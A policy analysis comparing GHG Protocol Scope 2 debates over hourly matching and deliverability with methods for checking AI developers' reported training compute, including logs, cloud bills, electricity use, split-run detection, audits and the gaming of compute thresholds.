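No country has required companies to match by the hour for long enough to measure the effect, so the evidence comes from computer models of power systems. The models find the lowest-cost mix of plants to build and run to meet demand in every hour. Researchers run a model without corporate buyers, then with buyers who follow a given matching rule, and compare the emissions.

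The review by Langer and colleagues found that annual matching makes little difference to emissions in such models. A company that needs clean power on its own grid in every hour must also pay for it when it is scarce, which supports plants and batteries the market would not otherwise build. Supporters of the GHG Protocol's proposal cited modelling from Princeton University's Zero Lab, the Technical University of Berlin and the International Energy Agency as evidence of this effect. They also cited a Princeton finding that using load profiles brings similar benefits to using metered data, and that even a flat profile improves on annual matching.

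WattTime, an American nonprofit that supplies data on power plant emissions, reads the literature the opposite way. In *GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision*, a guide for people commenting on the proposal, WattTime says an overwhelming body of academic research points to little or no climate benefit from the new requirements, at a much higher cost in most cases. The GHG Protocol accepts that annual matching can be effective, and cheaper than hourly matching, in some contexts.

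The two sides disagree partly because they have different tests in mind. The Princeton finding on load profiles applies to hourly matching combined with deliverability and new capacity, which researchers call the "three pillars". The GHG Protocol's proposal leaves out new capacity. If a company can meet the hourly rule with certificates from old dams and nuclear plants nearby, it need not pay for anything new, and results from models with all three tests do not carry over. Some respondents to the consultation raised the same objection in favor of a stricter rule, asking the Protocol to add the third test. The proposal's benefit would grow as demand for hourly certificates used up the existing supply, since the next buyer would have to pay for new plants.

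The case for hourly matching also depends on how much annual matching achieves now, because a stricter rule may drive some buyers away. Suppose that 100 megawatt-hours bought under annual matching add 10 megawatt-hours of new clean generation, and the same amount bought under hourly matching adds 50. The hourly rule then adds more clean generation unless purchases fall by at least 80%. If annual purchases already add 40, a 20% fall cancels the gain. The system models point toward the lower figure, and O'Shaughnessy's criticism of them points toward a higher one. Neither side has good evidence on how many buyers would leave.

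Estimates of the cost vary too widely to support firm conclusions. Respondents to the consultation cited models in which procurement costs rose by 50% to 200%. They also cited work by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, that estimated an increase of $1 to $255 per megawatt-hour over annual matching. For the 100-megawatt site, which uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, that is about $900,000 to $223 million a year.

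Much of this range depends on how close to 100% a company wants to get. Covering the last few windless winter nights requires batteries or power plants that sit idle most of the year. One respondent cited studies in which companies in some markets reached 70% to 95% for slightly more than the cost of annual matching, or even for less. The proposal would require companies only to report the level they reached, not to reach a particular one. But a company that has advertised 100% renewable power will find it expensive to keep making that claim.

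### Reporting the emissions a purchase avoids

Other critics think matching electricity use to generation is a distraction. They want companies to estimate how much their purchases change total emissions, wherever the power plants are. This is called consequential accounting, whereas attributional accounting divides existing emissions among users.

The calculation uses a marginal emissions rate, the emissions of the plants that would run more or less if demand changed slightly. WattTime describes a version that would apply to both sides of a company's activity:

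Net effect = (electricity used × marginal rate where it is used) − (clean generation bought × marginal rate where it is generated)

Suppose the site draws its 2,400 megawatt-hours a day from a grid with a marginal emissions rate of 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so its demand causes 960 tonnes. If its solar farm is on a coal-heavy grid with a rate of 0.9, the farm avoids 2,160 tonnes and net emissions fall by 1,200. If the farm is on a sunny grid with a midday rate of 0.2, it avoids 480 tonnes and net emissions rise by 480. The hourly match is 42% in both cases if the formula ignores location, and the deliverability test could reject the first farm while accepting the second.

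A serious objection to deliverability is that narrower boundaries would keep companies from investing where clean power would cut emissions most. Of the respondents who opposed it, 87% raised this concern. Some from Africa and Southeast Asia added that deliverability could divert money from countries that need new power plants. Supporters replied that such investments are valuable but belong in a separate report, because they don't reflect the electricity the company uses.

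Avoided emissions are much harder to verify than a match. The estimate depends on what would have happened without the purchase, which nobody can meter, so a company that picked its own assumptions could reach almost any figure. If developers would have built half of the solar farm's capacity anyway, the coal-grid figure falls from 2,160 tonnes to 1,080, and the company's net effect shrinks from minus 1,200 to minus 120.

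This problem would be worse if a metric estimated only the emissions that a company's purchases avoid. The GHG Protocol asked for comments on such a metric, and some respondents objected that it ignored the emissions that the company's own demand causes. Under that metric, the site in the example would report 2,160 tonnes avoided and could omit the 960 tonnes its demand causes.

The Protocol holds that companies may report avoided emissions alongside the Scope 2 total but never subtract them from it. A separate working group is writing the method for calculating them. Keeping the figure separate seems right while its assumptions remain so unsettled, but it gives companies little reason to calculate it, since most climate targets refer to the emissions inventory, which excludes it. Of the 517 people who said whether a separate metric would change their view of the Scope 2 proposal, 234 said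 it would not, 157 said it would at least somewhat, and 126 did not want one.

### The consultation

A working group of about 45 experts spent two years on the proposal before the GHG Protocol's Independent Standards Board approved it for comment in July 2025. The consultation ran from October 20, 2025 to January 31, 2026, six weeks longer than first planned, and drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries.

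The proposal would require hourly matching from large organizations, while those below a size limit could keep matching by the month or year. The deliverability requirement would apply more widely. Companies without hourly data could use load profiles instead, and a "legacy clause" could let existing long-term contracts count under the old rules.

Respondents rated each part from 1 to 5. The table shows the share who chose 4 or 5, for the larger respondent groups and for government institutions.

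| Respondent | Hourly matching | Deliverability | Exemptions | Legacy clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12% | 19% | 78% | 93% |
| Industry groups | 12% | 13% | 67% | 93% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 26% | 29% | 77% | 94% |
| Consultants | 33% | 48% | 78% | 87% |
| Nonprofits | 49% | 55% | 84% | 84% |
| Academics and researchers | 48% | 46% | 71% | 91% |
| Data and software providers | 81% | 80% | 72% | 75% |
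| Government institutions | 21% | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| All respondents | 22% | 30% | 76% | 90% |

Companies made up nearly half of those who rated hourly matching, and 82% of them gave it a 1 or 2. Their numbers do not fully explain the result, because only about a third of the others who rated it supported it. Respondents also chose to take part, so they may not be representative, and many had money at stake. Companies would pay for the change, and software providers could sell the tools for it. However, none of the six auditing firms that answered supported hourly matching, although it would bring them work. Support was 30% in Europe, 16% in North America and 15% in East Asia.

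Supporters mostly talked about credibility. Of these, 96% said the change would better reflect how grids work and stop claims such as using solar power at night, and 89% said it would reduce greenwashing. Another reason, given by 82%, was that it would create price signals for clean power at times and places where it is scarce. *Comments on the GHG Protocol Scope 2 Revision*, by researchers at the Eastern Switzerland University of Applied Sciences, argues that this matters most on grids that already have a lot of wind and solar, where progress might otherwise stall. According to the paper, specialist firms will probably handle much of the complexity by managing certificates for many customers at once, as electricity retailers do with power.

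Among opponents, 87% feared that a mandatory rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all, 86% cited the cost of data and audits, and 84% wanted hourly matching to be optional. Some said that registries in parts of Africa and Asia could not yet issue hourly certificates at scale.

In January, Apple's director of energy and global sustainability, Bob Redlinger, defended the current rules. Trellis' *What's next for new rules on power supply emissions* quotes him as saying that the rules should be judged by whether they get more clean energy built, and that the current ones "have been very successful". Companies contracted for nearly 128 gigawatts of clean energy in the United States from 2014 to November 2025, but the dispute is over how much of it developers would have built without the contracts.

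The worry about long-term contracts deserves more weight than the complaints about paperwork, because the evidence that certificates help finance new plants is strongest for those contracts. A retailer with hundreds of small shops can now add up their electricity use across the country and sign one large contract. If deliverability were required, it would need a separate contract in each region, and many of those would be too small to finance a plant. Three quarters of the opponents of deliverability expected companies to buy certificates on the spot market instead. If they were right, the proposal would have shifted buying from long-term contracts to spot certificates, for which the evidence of financing new plants is weaker.

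### Exemptions and old contracts

The two most popular parts of the proposal limit its reach. An exemption for smaller users need not leave out much electricity, because electricity use is concentrated among a few companies. One respondent cited CDP data in which 7% of companies accounted for more than 76% of the electricity that reporting companies bought.

Among respondents who named a size limit, the most popular was 50 gigawatt-hours a year in a region, which is a constant draw of 5.7 megawatts. Others proposed limits from 5 to 500 gigawatt-hours. Any such limit has the same problem as a compute threshold. A company that uses 80 gigawatt-hours could get under the limit by dividing its sites between two subsidiaries that use 40 each, and some respondents warned of this kind of splitting. Others pointed out that a company just below the limit might put off replacing its gas boilers with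 electric heating, because the extra electricity would take it over the limit. They suggested a buffer zone or an average over several years, which would at least stop companies from moving in and out of the rule.

The legacy clause would protect contracts that companies signed in good faith, some of which run to 2040. Without it, a contract could lose much of its value to the buyer halfway through, and future buyers would have reason to expect the same of theirs. But under the clause, two companies with identical electricity use could report very different emissions for a decade or more, with only a footnote to explain why.

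The cutoff date would determine the size of that group. Most respondents wanted to protect every contract signed before the new rules take effect. Others wanted to protect only those signed before the rules are published, to prevent a rush to sign deals that would fail the new tests. If the rules were published in late 2027 and took effect in 2030, the later cutoff would give companies more than two years to sign such deals, and a 15-year contract signed in 2029 would count under the old rules until 2044.

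### The board's decision in July 2026

In July 2026 the board told the working group to refine several approaches to market-based reporting and resolve the open questions, without adopting or abandoning the proposal. The approaches are meant to reflect two views of how company purchases cut emissions. One is that purchases do the most good when many companies buy and face few barriers. The other is that companies should claim clean power only when their claims correspond to growth in clean generation. The GHG Protocol concluded from the responses that its original proposal might satisfy neither camp, because the exemptions weaken the strict rules, which still deter buyers.

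If each company may choose one of the approaches, companies will tend to pick whichever gives the lowest figure, and the new standard will repeat a weakness of the 2015 Guidance. If every company must report all of them, readers can compare companies but will face three or more totals for the same electricity.

The timetable is uncertain. In January the plan was to publish a second draft during 2026 and take comments for 60 days, but the GHG Protocol's July summary mentions only "any additional public consultation". None appears to have opened by early December. A 60-day consultation starting then would run into February 2027, which is tight but possible for a standard due in late 2027. Companies would then have several years before the new rules became mandatory.

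Carbon accounting remains a sensitive subject. In *Carbon Accounting May Be the Most Important Climate Fight*, published in October, Worland (2026) describes interviews with chief executives that turned guarded or quiet as soon as the topic came up.

### Hydrogen rules

Governments had already put all three tests into law for hydrogen, and respondents on both sides of the Atlantic cited those rules. Making hydrogen by splitting water takes roughly 55 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram. On a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, that causes about 22 kilograms of emissions per kilogram of hydrogen, around twice as much as making it from natural gas. A producer that could cancel those emissions on paper with cheap annual certificates would collect a subsidy for clean hydrogen while raising emissions.

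The EU's rule for renewable hydrogen, as adopted in 2023, generally requires new wind or solar plants in the same electricity pricing zone. Producers may match their electricity use to the plants' output by the month until the end of 2029 and must match it by the hour from 2030. Industry groups have lobbied to delay hourly matching. The American hydrogen tax credit, known as 45V and worth up to $3 per kilogram, has similar requirements under rules the Treasury issued in January 2025, with annual matching until 2030 and hourly matching after that.

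In July 2025, Congress shortened the American program by requiring plants to begin construction before 2028, five years earlier than under the original law, but it left the matching rules unchanged. A plant that opens in 2029 could claim the credit for ten years, nearly all of them under the hourly rule. Neither the European nor the American hourly requirement has taken effect yet, so neither provides evidence of how well hourly matching works in practice.

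Both laws make the tests a condition of a subsidy, so the tests are easier to defend than a reporting standard. A hydrogen producer that finds the rules too expensive can give up the subsidy, but a company that reports its emissions usually cannot opt out of the standard.

### The new disclosure for climate targets

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks corporate climate targets, has moved faster than the GHG Protocol. The first draft of its new standard asked companies to match their electricity by hour and place where possible. The second would have required large users to match a growing share by the hour. The final version, released in June 2026, dropped that requirement after companies complained about missing data and possible harm to long-term contracts.

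SBTi's *Understanding Scope 2 in the Updated Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026) describes the standard's three tests as "near, new and now". The first two are binding. Certificates must come from a place that could plausibly serve the company, and generally from plants no more than 15 years old, with exceptions for some existing contracts. Companies can still show progress toward their targets with annual rather than hourly matching, but large users must also publish their hourly match.

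*The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (Hans and Mooldijk, 2026) puts the threshold for large users at 10 gigawatt-hours a year. Companies can also earn optional recognition if they match at least 50% of their use by the hour until 2030, 75% until 2035 and 90% after that. The site with 240 megawatts of solar would have to publish its 42% hourly match, which is too low for recognition. Adding wind at night would raise the match to 77%, enough to qualify until 2035.

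Hans and Mooldijk of the NewClimate Institute, a research organization, call the retreat a missed opportunity. But the disclosure will produce data on how far real companies are from an hourly match, which the GHG Protocol's consultation lacked. SBTi plans to gather evidence for a future revision, and says it wants to follow the GHG Protocol's direction without prejudging the result. The disclosure still stood in late November, when *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026) reported that it could lead some large British businesses to review tariffs sold to them as fully renewable. However, the disclosure will spread slowly because companies can keep setting targets under the previous standard until the end of 2027.

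### Google's hourly certificates

An hourly certificate, also called a granular certificate, records the hour in which the plant generated the electricity, which an ordinary certificate doesn't. The registry uses the plant's meter readings to issue certificates for each hour's output, and the buyer can cancel them only against electricity used in the same hour. Some plants generate less than a megawatt-hour in an hour, so registries may also have to issue certificates for smaller amounts.

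Google has done more than any other company to get registries to offer hourly certificates. It worked with M-RETS and APX, which run American registries, so that generators and buyers could cancel certificates by the hour. EnergyTag (2026), a nonprofit that promotes hourly accounting, maintains an open standard for issuing hourly certificates. Google was still expanding its use of them in November 2026, according to *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* (Stauffer, 2026).

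Google aims to run on carbon-free power in every hour by 2030, and Microsoft has made a similar commitment. Google has matched 100% of its annual electricity use with renewable purchases since 2017. When use is matched hour by hour, however, Reister's *The Path to 24/7 Carbon-Free Energy* puts the carbon-free share for 2023 at 64%, even with the clean share of grid power included. Ten of Google's regions were already at 90% or more.

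Google's progress varies by region. In Germany, it extended a contract with the energy company ENGIE that combines wind, solar, batteries and pumped hydropower, and the Global Renewables Alliance's *Google and ENGIE Advance New Model for High-impact Corporate Sourcing* projects 85% carbon-free power there in 2026. In the United States, where Google is building most of its new data centers, S&P Global (2026) expects the company to struggle because its demand is growing faster than the grids are getting cleaner. Under annual matching, Google could hide that problem by buying more certificates, but under hourly matching those certificates would have to cover the hours in which its data centers run on fossil power.

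## Checking a reported compute figure

Hourly certificates are based on a power plant's meter readings, but no outside party meters a training run. A regulator or auditor who doubts a developer's total has to compare it with records that companies keep for other reasons, such as billing and maintenance.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it establishes | How precise it is | Who holds it |
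|---|---|---|---|
| Workload logs | Which jobs ran, on which chips and for how long | Good for chip-hours, but a FLOP total also needs utilization | The developer, and partly its cloud provider |
| Cloud bills | How much chip time the developer rented | Good for chip-hours, but includes work other than training | The cloud provider and the developer |
| Chip inventories | The most that a company could have computed | An upper limit, often many times the real figure | The owner and the companies that sold the chips |
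| Electricity use | Roughly how many chips were working, and when | Off by a factor of two or more | The data center and its electricity supplier |
| Model size and training data | How many operations a run needed | Within about 6% in one case | The developer |

How precisely a reported compute figure can be checked depends on which facts about the training run are known. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. It also reports that large runs usually last two to four months and that language models usually achieve 20% to 60% utilization. Someone who knew only the number of chips and these typical ranges would calculate a total between 1.7 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That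 whole range is above the European threshold, but only the top of it reaches the American one. Knowing the exact length of the run would narrow the range from sixfold to threefold.

The shortcut formula, which uses the number of parameters and training tokens, gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A more detailed calculation, which accounts for the very long texts in about 5% of the training, gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

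Chip inventories are the least precise evidence. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which at 40% utilization could perform 10^26 FLOP in just over eight days. A regulator can use an inventory to decide which companies to question, but not to work out what they trained. President Biden's executive order required companies to report any cluster above 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s, but that requirement ended when the order was revoked.

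Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so their invoices are a close record of rented time. The companies also collect technical data, such as the traffic between machines, that helps distinguish a large training run from other work. But an invoice gives only an upper limit on the compute used in one run, because the customer may also have used the chips for experiments or to serve its own users.

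Electricity use gives a rough estimate of chip-hours. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 8.4 million kilowatt-hours is enough for 12 million chip-hours at that draw. Those chip-hours amount to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 20% utilization and 2.6 × 10^25 at 60%, and the European threshold of 10^25 lies between the two. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a few ordinary meters can measure a whole data center, but the reading then includes cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately could require redesigning the servers.

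Workload logs come closest to a complete account because they list individual jobs, but the developer writes them. Even advanced chips such as the H100 have no built-in sealed logging, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), so an auditor has to trust whoever runs the machines or find a second record. Logs for every chip would also be hard to manage because, in a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster.

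### Comparing two estimates

Erben and colleagues distinguish between a provider that understates the compute of a model it has declared and one that does not declare the model at all.

Under one proposal, the provider of a declared model would calculate its total training compute both from the chips used and from the model's size and data. The regulator could add a third estimate from the electricity used. If the estimates differed by more than a factor of ten, or contradicted other information about the training, the regulator would have evidence of a violation. The comparison takes little work, but it relies on the underlying documents being genuine, because the estimates would still agree if a provider falsified the documents consistently.

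The comparison is also weak near a threshold, because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. A provider that reported 6 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that took 1.2 × 10^25 would be within that margin. The regulator would do better to ask for measured inputs after training. Crashes should explain little of any remaining gap. During Llama 3's training, chips failed about every three hours, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this lowered utilization by only 1%.

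A cloud provider's records are better evidence because the developer didn't write them, though they are less independent if the two belong to the same company. Around 75% of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments to compel their operators to supply records. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider to confirm its figures.

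For undeclared models, the study suggests mapping large clusters, checking the identities of large cloud customers, and estimating compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI found that estimates from scores are rough. They might expose a developer that had understated its compute many times over, but they cannot settle a case near the threshold.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

An auditor who has confirmed one run still doesn't know whether the same chips did something else. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, study how governments could check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI. They divide the work into four claims that an inspector must establish:

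- The developer trained and ran its models as it declared.
- Those models and their data comply with the rules.
- The known data centers did no large undeclared work.
- No large data center is hidden.

A compute threshold depends on all of these except the second, which mostly concerns safety tests and banned data.

To check a known data center, an inspector can compare the chip-hours it recorded with those that the declared work needed:

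Chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Suppose a developer declares 4 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s, and the inspector assumes 50% utilization. At that rate, the declared training would take about 22.5 million chip-hours. If meters show 30 million active chip-hours, the other 7.5 million would be enough for another 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP at the same utilization. But the developer may instead have achieved only 37% utilization, which is close to what Meta reported for Llama 3.

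Assuming high utilization makes undeclared work harder to overlook, but it also makes less efficient developers look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could settle such cases by repeating part of the declared work on trusted machines, or by comparing the chips' power use over time with the pattern the declared work should produce. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a check of this type, using the current a chip draws. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way for an operator to show an auditor that its cluster ran no undeclared work.

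Staff are another source of evidence. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. To hide a large run, a company would have to keep many of its staff silent or unaware of it. Baker and colleagues think governments could introduce whistleblower programs and staff interviews sooner than other methods, though they can't say how reliable these would be against a small, loyal team.

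The study draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, not on a trial. It concludes that governments could eventually use six largely separate methods, from features built into chips to whistleblowers, and finds a plausible answer to every technical problem it identifies. But it assumes that governments will cooperate on inspections, that the AI work being checked uses thousands of chips for months, and that researchers will make substantial progress on equipment that doesn't exist yet.

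The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats the amount and allocation of compute as verifiable now or in the near future, but *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) finds the technical tools still not ready to deploy. The latter is a December survey by the forum user David (in Somerville), who is not a specialist. Both can be right, because in one case the tools have to withstand a hostile government, while in the other a company may hand over its records because the law requires it.

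### One run spread over several accounts

Developers can also divide a run between cloud accounts, so that no single bill shows the total. Seferis and Fist, who compared this with splitting bank deposits, argue that cloud providers could detect it. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
- Those providers can record a job's size, speed and network traffic without reading the customer's code or data.
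- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- Developers want to finish a model within about 18 months, so a method that would force them to take three years or more is good enough.

Information sharing is the assumption furthest from current practice. Seferis and Fist say it is only partly in place and expect the main obstacles to be political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to coordinate.

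In this method, a provider first sorts jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. A job counts as training if all three are above set limits, and as potential training if only one or two are. The limit for total operations is about 10^24, well below the legal threshold of 10^26, so that the pieces of a larger run still show up.

The provider then adds up a customer's jobs that ran one after another and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to reach it within about three years, the customer is due for an inspection. The two runs in the earlier example, of 8 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 operations, both count as potential training and add up to more than 10^26. The provider also combines jobs from different accounts if the identity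 checks link the accounts.

Seferis and Fist support this by reasoning through each scenario and do not test it on real cloud records. They accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford frontier training. But there could be more false alarms than that suggests. It takes only about 1,100 H100s, running at peak speed, to reach 10^26 operations in three years. Many companies could rent that many, and a one-week job at that speed would be enough to trigger an inspection. Fifty unrelated jobs of 2 × 10^24 operations, run one after another, would also add up to 10^26.

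An inspector could clear these customers by checking whether each job started from parameters that an earlier job saved. A provider can't do this under the proposal because it doesn't see the customer's code or data. The method also relies on the heavy traffic that large training runs generate between machines, so Seferis and Fist want regulators to follow research on distributed training and adjust the limits accordingly.

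### How small the error could be

Dean and Larsen propose that AI companies regularly publish their compute shares. They do not expect the basic version of their proposal to withstand heavy pressure to misreport, but they estimate that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. The 6% is their judgment about a proposed system, not a measured error rate.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says any such audit has to establish that the compute auditors can see matches the company's claim and that there is no other compute they can't see. Even a very careful review of the logs would not detect work on machines the logs don't cover, so the 6% can hold only if the auditors also have a reliable inventory of machines.

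The effect depends on what the 6% is a share of. Suppose a rule caps capabilities research at 20% of compute and a company reports exactly 20%. If the error is 6% of the company's total compute, the true share could be 26%, which is 30% more research than the rule allows. If the error is 6% of the reported figure, the true share could be 21.2%.

An error of 6% would be much smaller than the Commission's 30% tolerance for training compute, but the two aren't directly comparable because Dean and Larsen's reports count chip-hours. A regulator would still need a utilization rate to convert those to FLOP. Even a FLOP total accurate to 6% would leave some cases near the 10^25 threshold unresolved, because a model reported at 9.6 × 10^24 could have taken 1.02 × 10^25.

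### What regulators can demand

The European Commission has the broadest powers to obtain these records. The AI Act requires providers' technical documentation to state the computational resources used in training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption, although some open models are exempt. Under Article 91, the Commission can request this documentation and further information. Erben and colleagues think these powers are enough to obtain the inputs for several estimates. The Commission's guidelines let providers choose between two counting methods, but the Commission could ask for the figures behind the method a provider didn't choose.

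Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine a provider that answers such a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers don't depend on the 10^25 threshold, so the Commission can question a provider that claims to be just below it. Employees can also help, because the Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report violations.

California's SB 53 gives regulators less to check, because the transparency report it requires does not have to include a compute figure. Singer and colleagues describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies can test their claims.

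The law's penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to developers above its revenue test. They cover materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the developer's own safety framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A false compute total doesn't clearly fit either description. If a large developer understated its compute and published nothing, the state would have a stronger case for failure to publish, but it would first have to learn that the total was wrong. If companies put compute reports in their safety frameworks, as Dean and Larsen suggest, a large developer's false report would be easier to penalize.

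Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made a voluntary commitment to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Whether the auditors will check compute may depend on the minimum standards for internal controls, which are due by January 31, 2027. Those standards could reasonably cover compute logs, because a company can't defend a compute total if it doesn't control the logs behind it.

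Neither these auditors nor the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are likely to find a developer that has wrongly placed itself below a threshold. The six companies volunteered, and the Illinois audits apply only to developers that the law already covers. To find such a developer, a regulator needs the power to question companies that say the law doesn't apply to them.

### Confidentiality and cost

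Developers have good reason to protect some of this evidence. The architecture and training data size that give the most precise compute estimate are also among a company's most valuable secrets, and a leak from an auditor could help competitors or foreign governments.

Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method because the number of chips, the length of the run and the average utilization reveal much less about how a company builds its models than the architecture does. The hardware method is less precise, but a regulator could limit this problem by asking for the architecture only when a total is close to the threshold. The AI Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets in the documents it receives.

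Where companies or governments distrust the inspector, the inspector could use a computer that both sides have examined. The developer would load its records, and the computer would run the agreed tests and release only the result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes an arrangement of this kind, in which the inspector receives only a disclosure in an agreed format. According to the overview, checking only a total, such as a model's training FLOP, would probably not be enough for an agreement between rival states. Inspectors would need to look more closely at the work itself, which would make confidentiality harder to protect.

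Some customers' contracts prevent an AI company from keeping their conversations, so Dean and Larsen's logs would leave out those transcripts. An auditor could still see the chip-hours, model and token count, but would find it harder to tell whether a large "customer" was really doing the company's research.

Cost depends mainly on how much the inspector trusts the operator. Baker and colleagues estimate that narrow margins of error could require millions of sensors or network devices, one for every data center AI chip. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise. They also warn that excessive verification could slow innovation and concentrate information and power in the inspecting body.

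Regulators enforcing domestic thresholds can start with much less evidence. Cloud providers already collect most of the data that Erben and colleagues would use, and developers track their chip-hours because chip-hours are expensive. A regulator could ask every developer for a short calculation, and request supporting logs and bills only when the total is near the threshold or the estimates disagree. The cost would be hardest on small developers near the threshold, because preparing similar documents would take a larger share of their budget.

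## Designing a compute figure that is hard to game

Checking can expose a developer that breaks a counting rule, but when the rule itself allows a low figure, the rule needs to be improved. Scope 2 reporting has had this problem for ten years, and some of that experience applies to compute.

### Goodhart's law

When people use a measure to control behavior, it usually becomes a worse measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers rely on it to steer people. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, lists four ways in which this happens. All of them apply to compute thresholds:

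- The measure and the goal correlate imperfectly. Some models just under 10^26 FLOP will be much more capable than others with the same total.
- The correlation fails outside the range in which people observed it. Lawmakers chose compute when pre-training took 90% to 99% of the total, according to Epoch AI, and developers have since moved away from that pattern.
- Changing the measure does not change the goal. A developer that leaves synthetic data out of its count reports a lower total for an equally capable model.
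- Somebody with other aims acts on the measure. Developers know where the threshold is and can choose their conventions accordingly.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of the law, in which further optimizing the measure becomes useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. A compute threshold would be useless if every developer near it reported 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, and harmful if developers moved training to a less careful affiliate to stay under it. Nobody has measured how far compute and risk diverge in extreme cases, so lawmakers can't use the proof to predict which outcome to expect.

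This pressure is strongest just below a threshold. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a paper on laws precise enough for software to apply, looks at the share of companies whose conduct falls close to a legal boundary. A regulator could track the share of compute totals that fall close to the threshold, but there are so few developers that two or three models just below 10^26 could be a coincidence.

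### Loopholes in compute and electricity

| Loophole in compute | Closest counterpart in electricity | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out computation, such as synthetic data | A narrow reporting boundary | Close |
| Dividing training between companies | Two companies claiming the same clean power | Poor |
| Averaging capabilities research over a quarter | Matching certificates over a year | Close, but no compute law uses averages |
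| Choosing a favorable utilization rate or chip conversion ratio | Choosing a favorable emission factor | Partial |

A company can follow a compute rule and still leave computation out of its total, just as it can leave out emissions by drawing a narrow boundary. But a company that excludes a joint venture from its own emissions may still have to report its share separately, in Scope 3. Compute rules have no such category, so omitted operations go unreported. Lawmakers could create one by requiring companies to report, on a separate line, related computation that the legal total excludes.

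When two companies claim the same hydropower, they count one quantity twice. Splitting a training effort between two companies causes nearly the opposite problem, because each counts its own part correctly and the parts add up to the whole, but neither reaches the threshold. Electricity accounting corrects double claims with a residual mix, which makes everybody's figures add up. That would not help with split training, where the figures already add up and one company has to report the whole amount.

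Averaging works the same way in both fields, but in compute it matters only for proposed caps on compute shares, because a threshold on a model's cumulative compute involves no averaging.

Scope 2 reporting is a closer parallel for some favorable compute estimates than for others. A company can calculate its emissions by multiplying its electricity use by either the grid average or the rate on its certificates. No measurement can show which is right, because the choice is about how to divide emissions among customers. Utilization, by contrast, has a true value that a developer can measure after training. The conversion rate between two kinds of chip is closer to an emission factor, so regulators could publish one table of rates for everyone.

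### Where the comparison fails

Each operation in a training run takes place on a particular chip that somebody owns or rents, so records can usually show who used the compute. Scope 2 reporting needs a convention for assigning emissions because grid electricity can't be traced to individual customers. A compute rule still needs some way to allocate the compute used to produce a teacher model or dataset that many models share.

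Compute also has no certificate market, so a developer can't spend a few dollars on certificates and report 10^26 FLOP as zero. Much of the Scope 2 debate, including whether buying certificates leads to new power plants, would become relevant to compute rules only if lawmakers adopted tradable permits or discounts for safety work.

Compute rules also cover far fewer companies than emissions reporting does. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. A regulator can ask each of them to explain its figure, which would be impractical for the thousands of companies that report emissions. However, the developers with the most reason to choose a narrow count are just below the reporting threshold, where they file nothing. If most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less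 than 10^26 FLOP to train, as McCandlish said, that group may include leading companies.

Finally, a developer benefits from staying just under a compute threshold, whereas every tonne changes an emissions total. A compute rule therefore needs full accuracy only near the threshold, and regulators can accept rough figures from developers far from it.

### One model under several conventions

Suppose a California developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 1.5 × 10^25 to generate private training data with another of its models. After release, an affiliate with the same parent company fine-tunes the model with another 1 × 10^25. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP.

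| What the rule counts | Total | Over 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| Both, plus the affiliate's fine-tuning | 9 × 10^25 | No |
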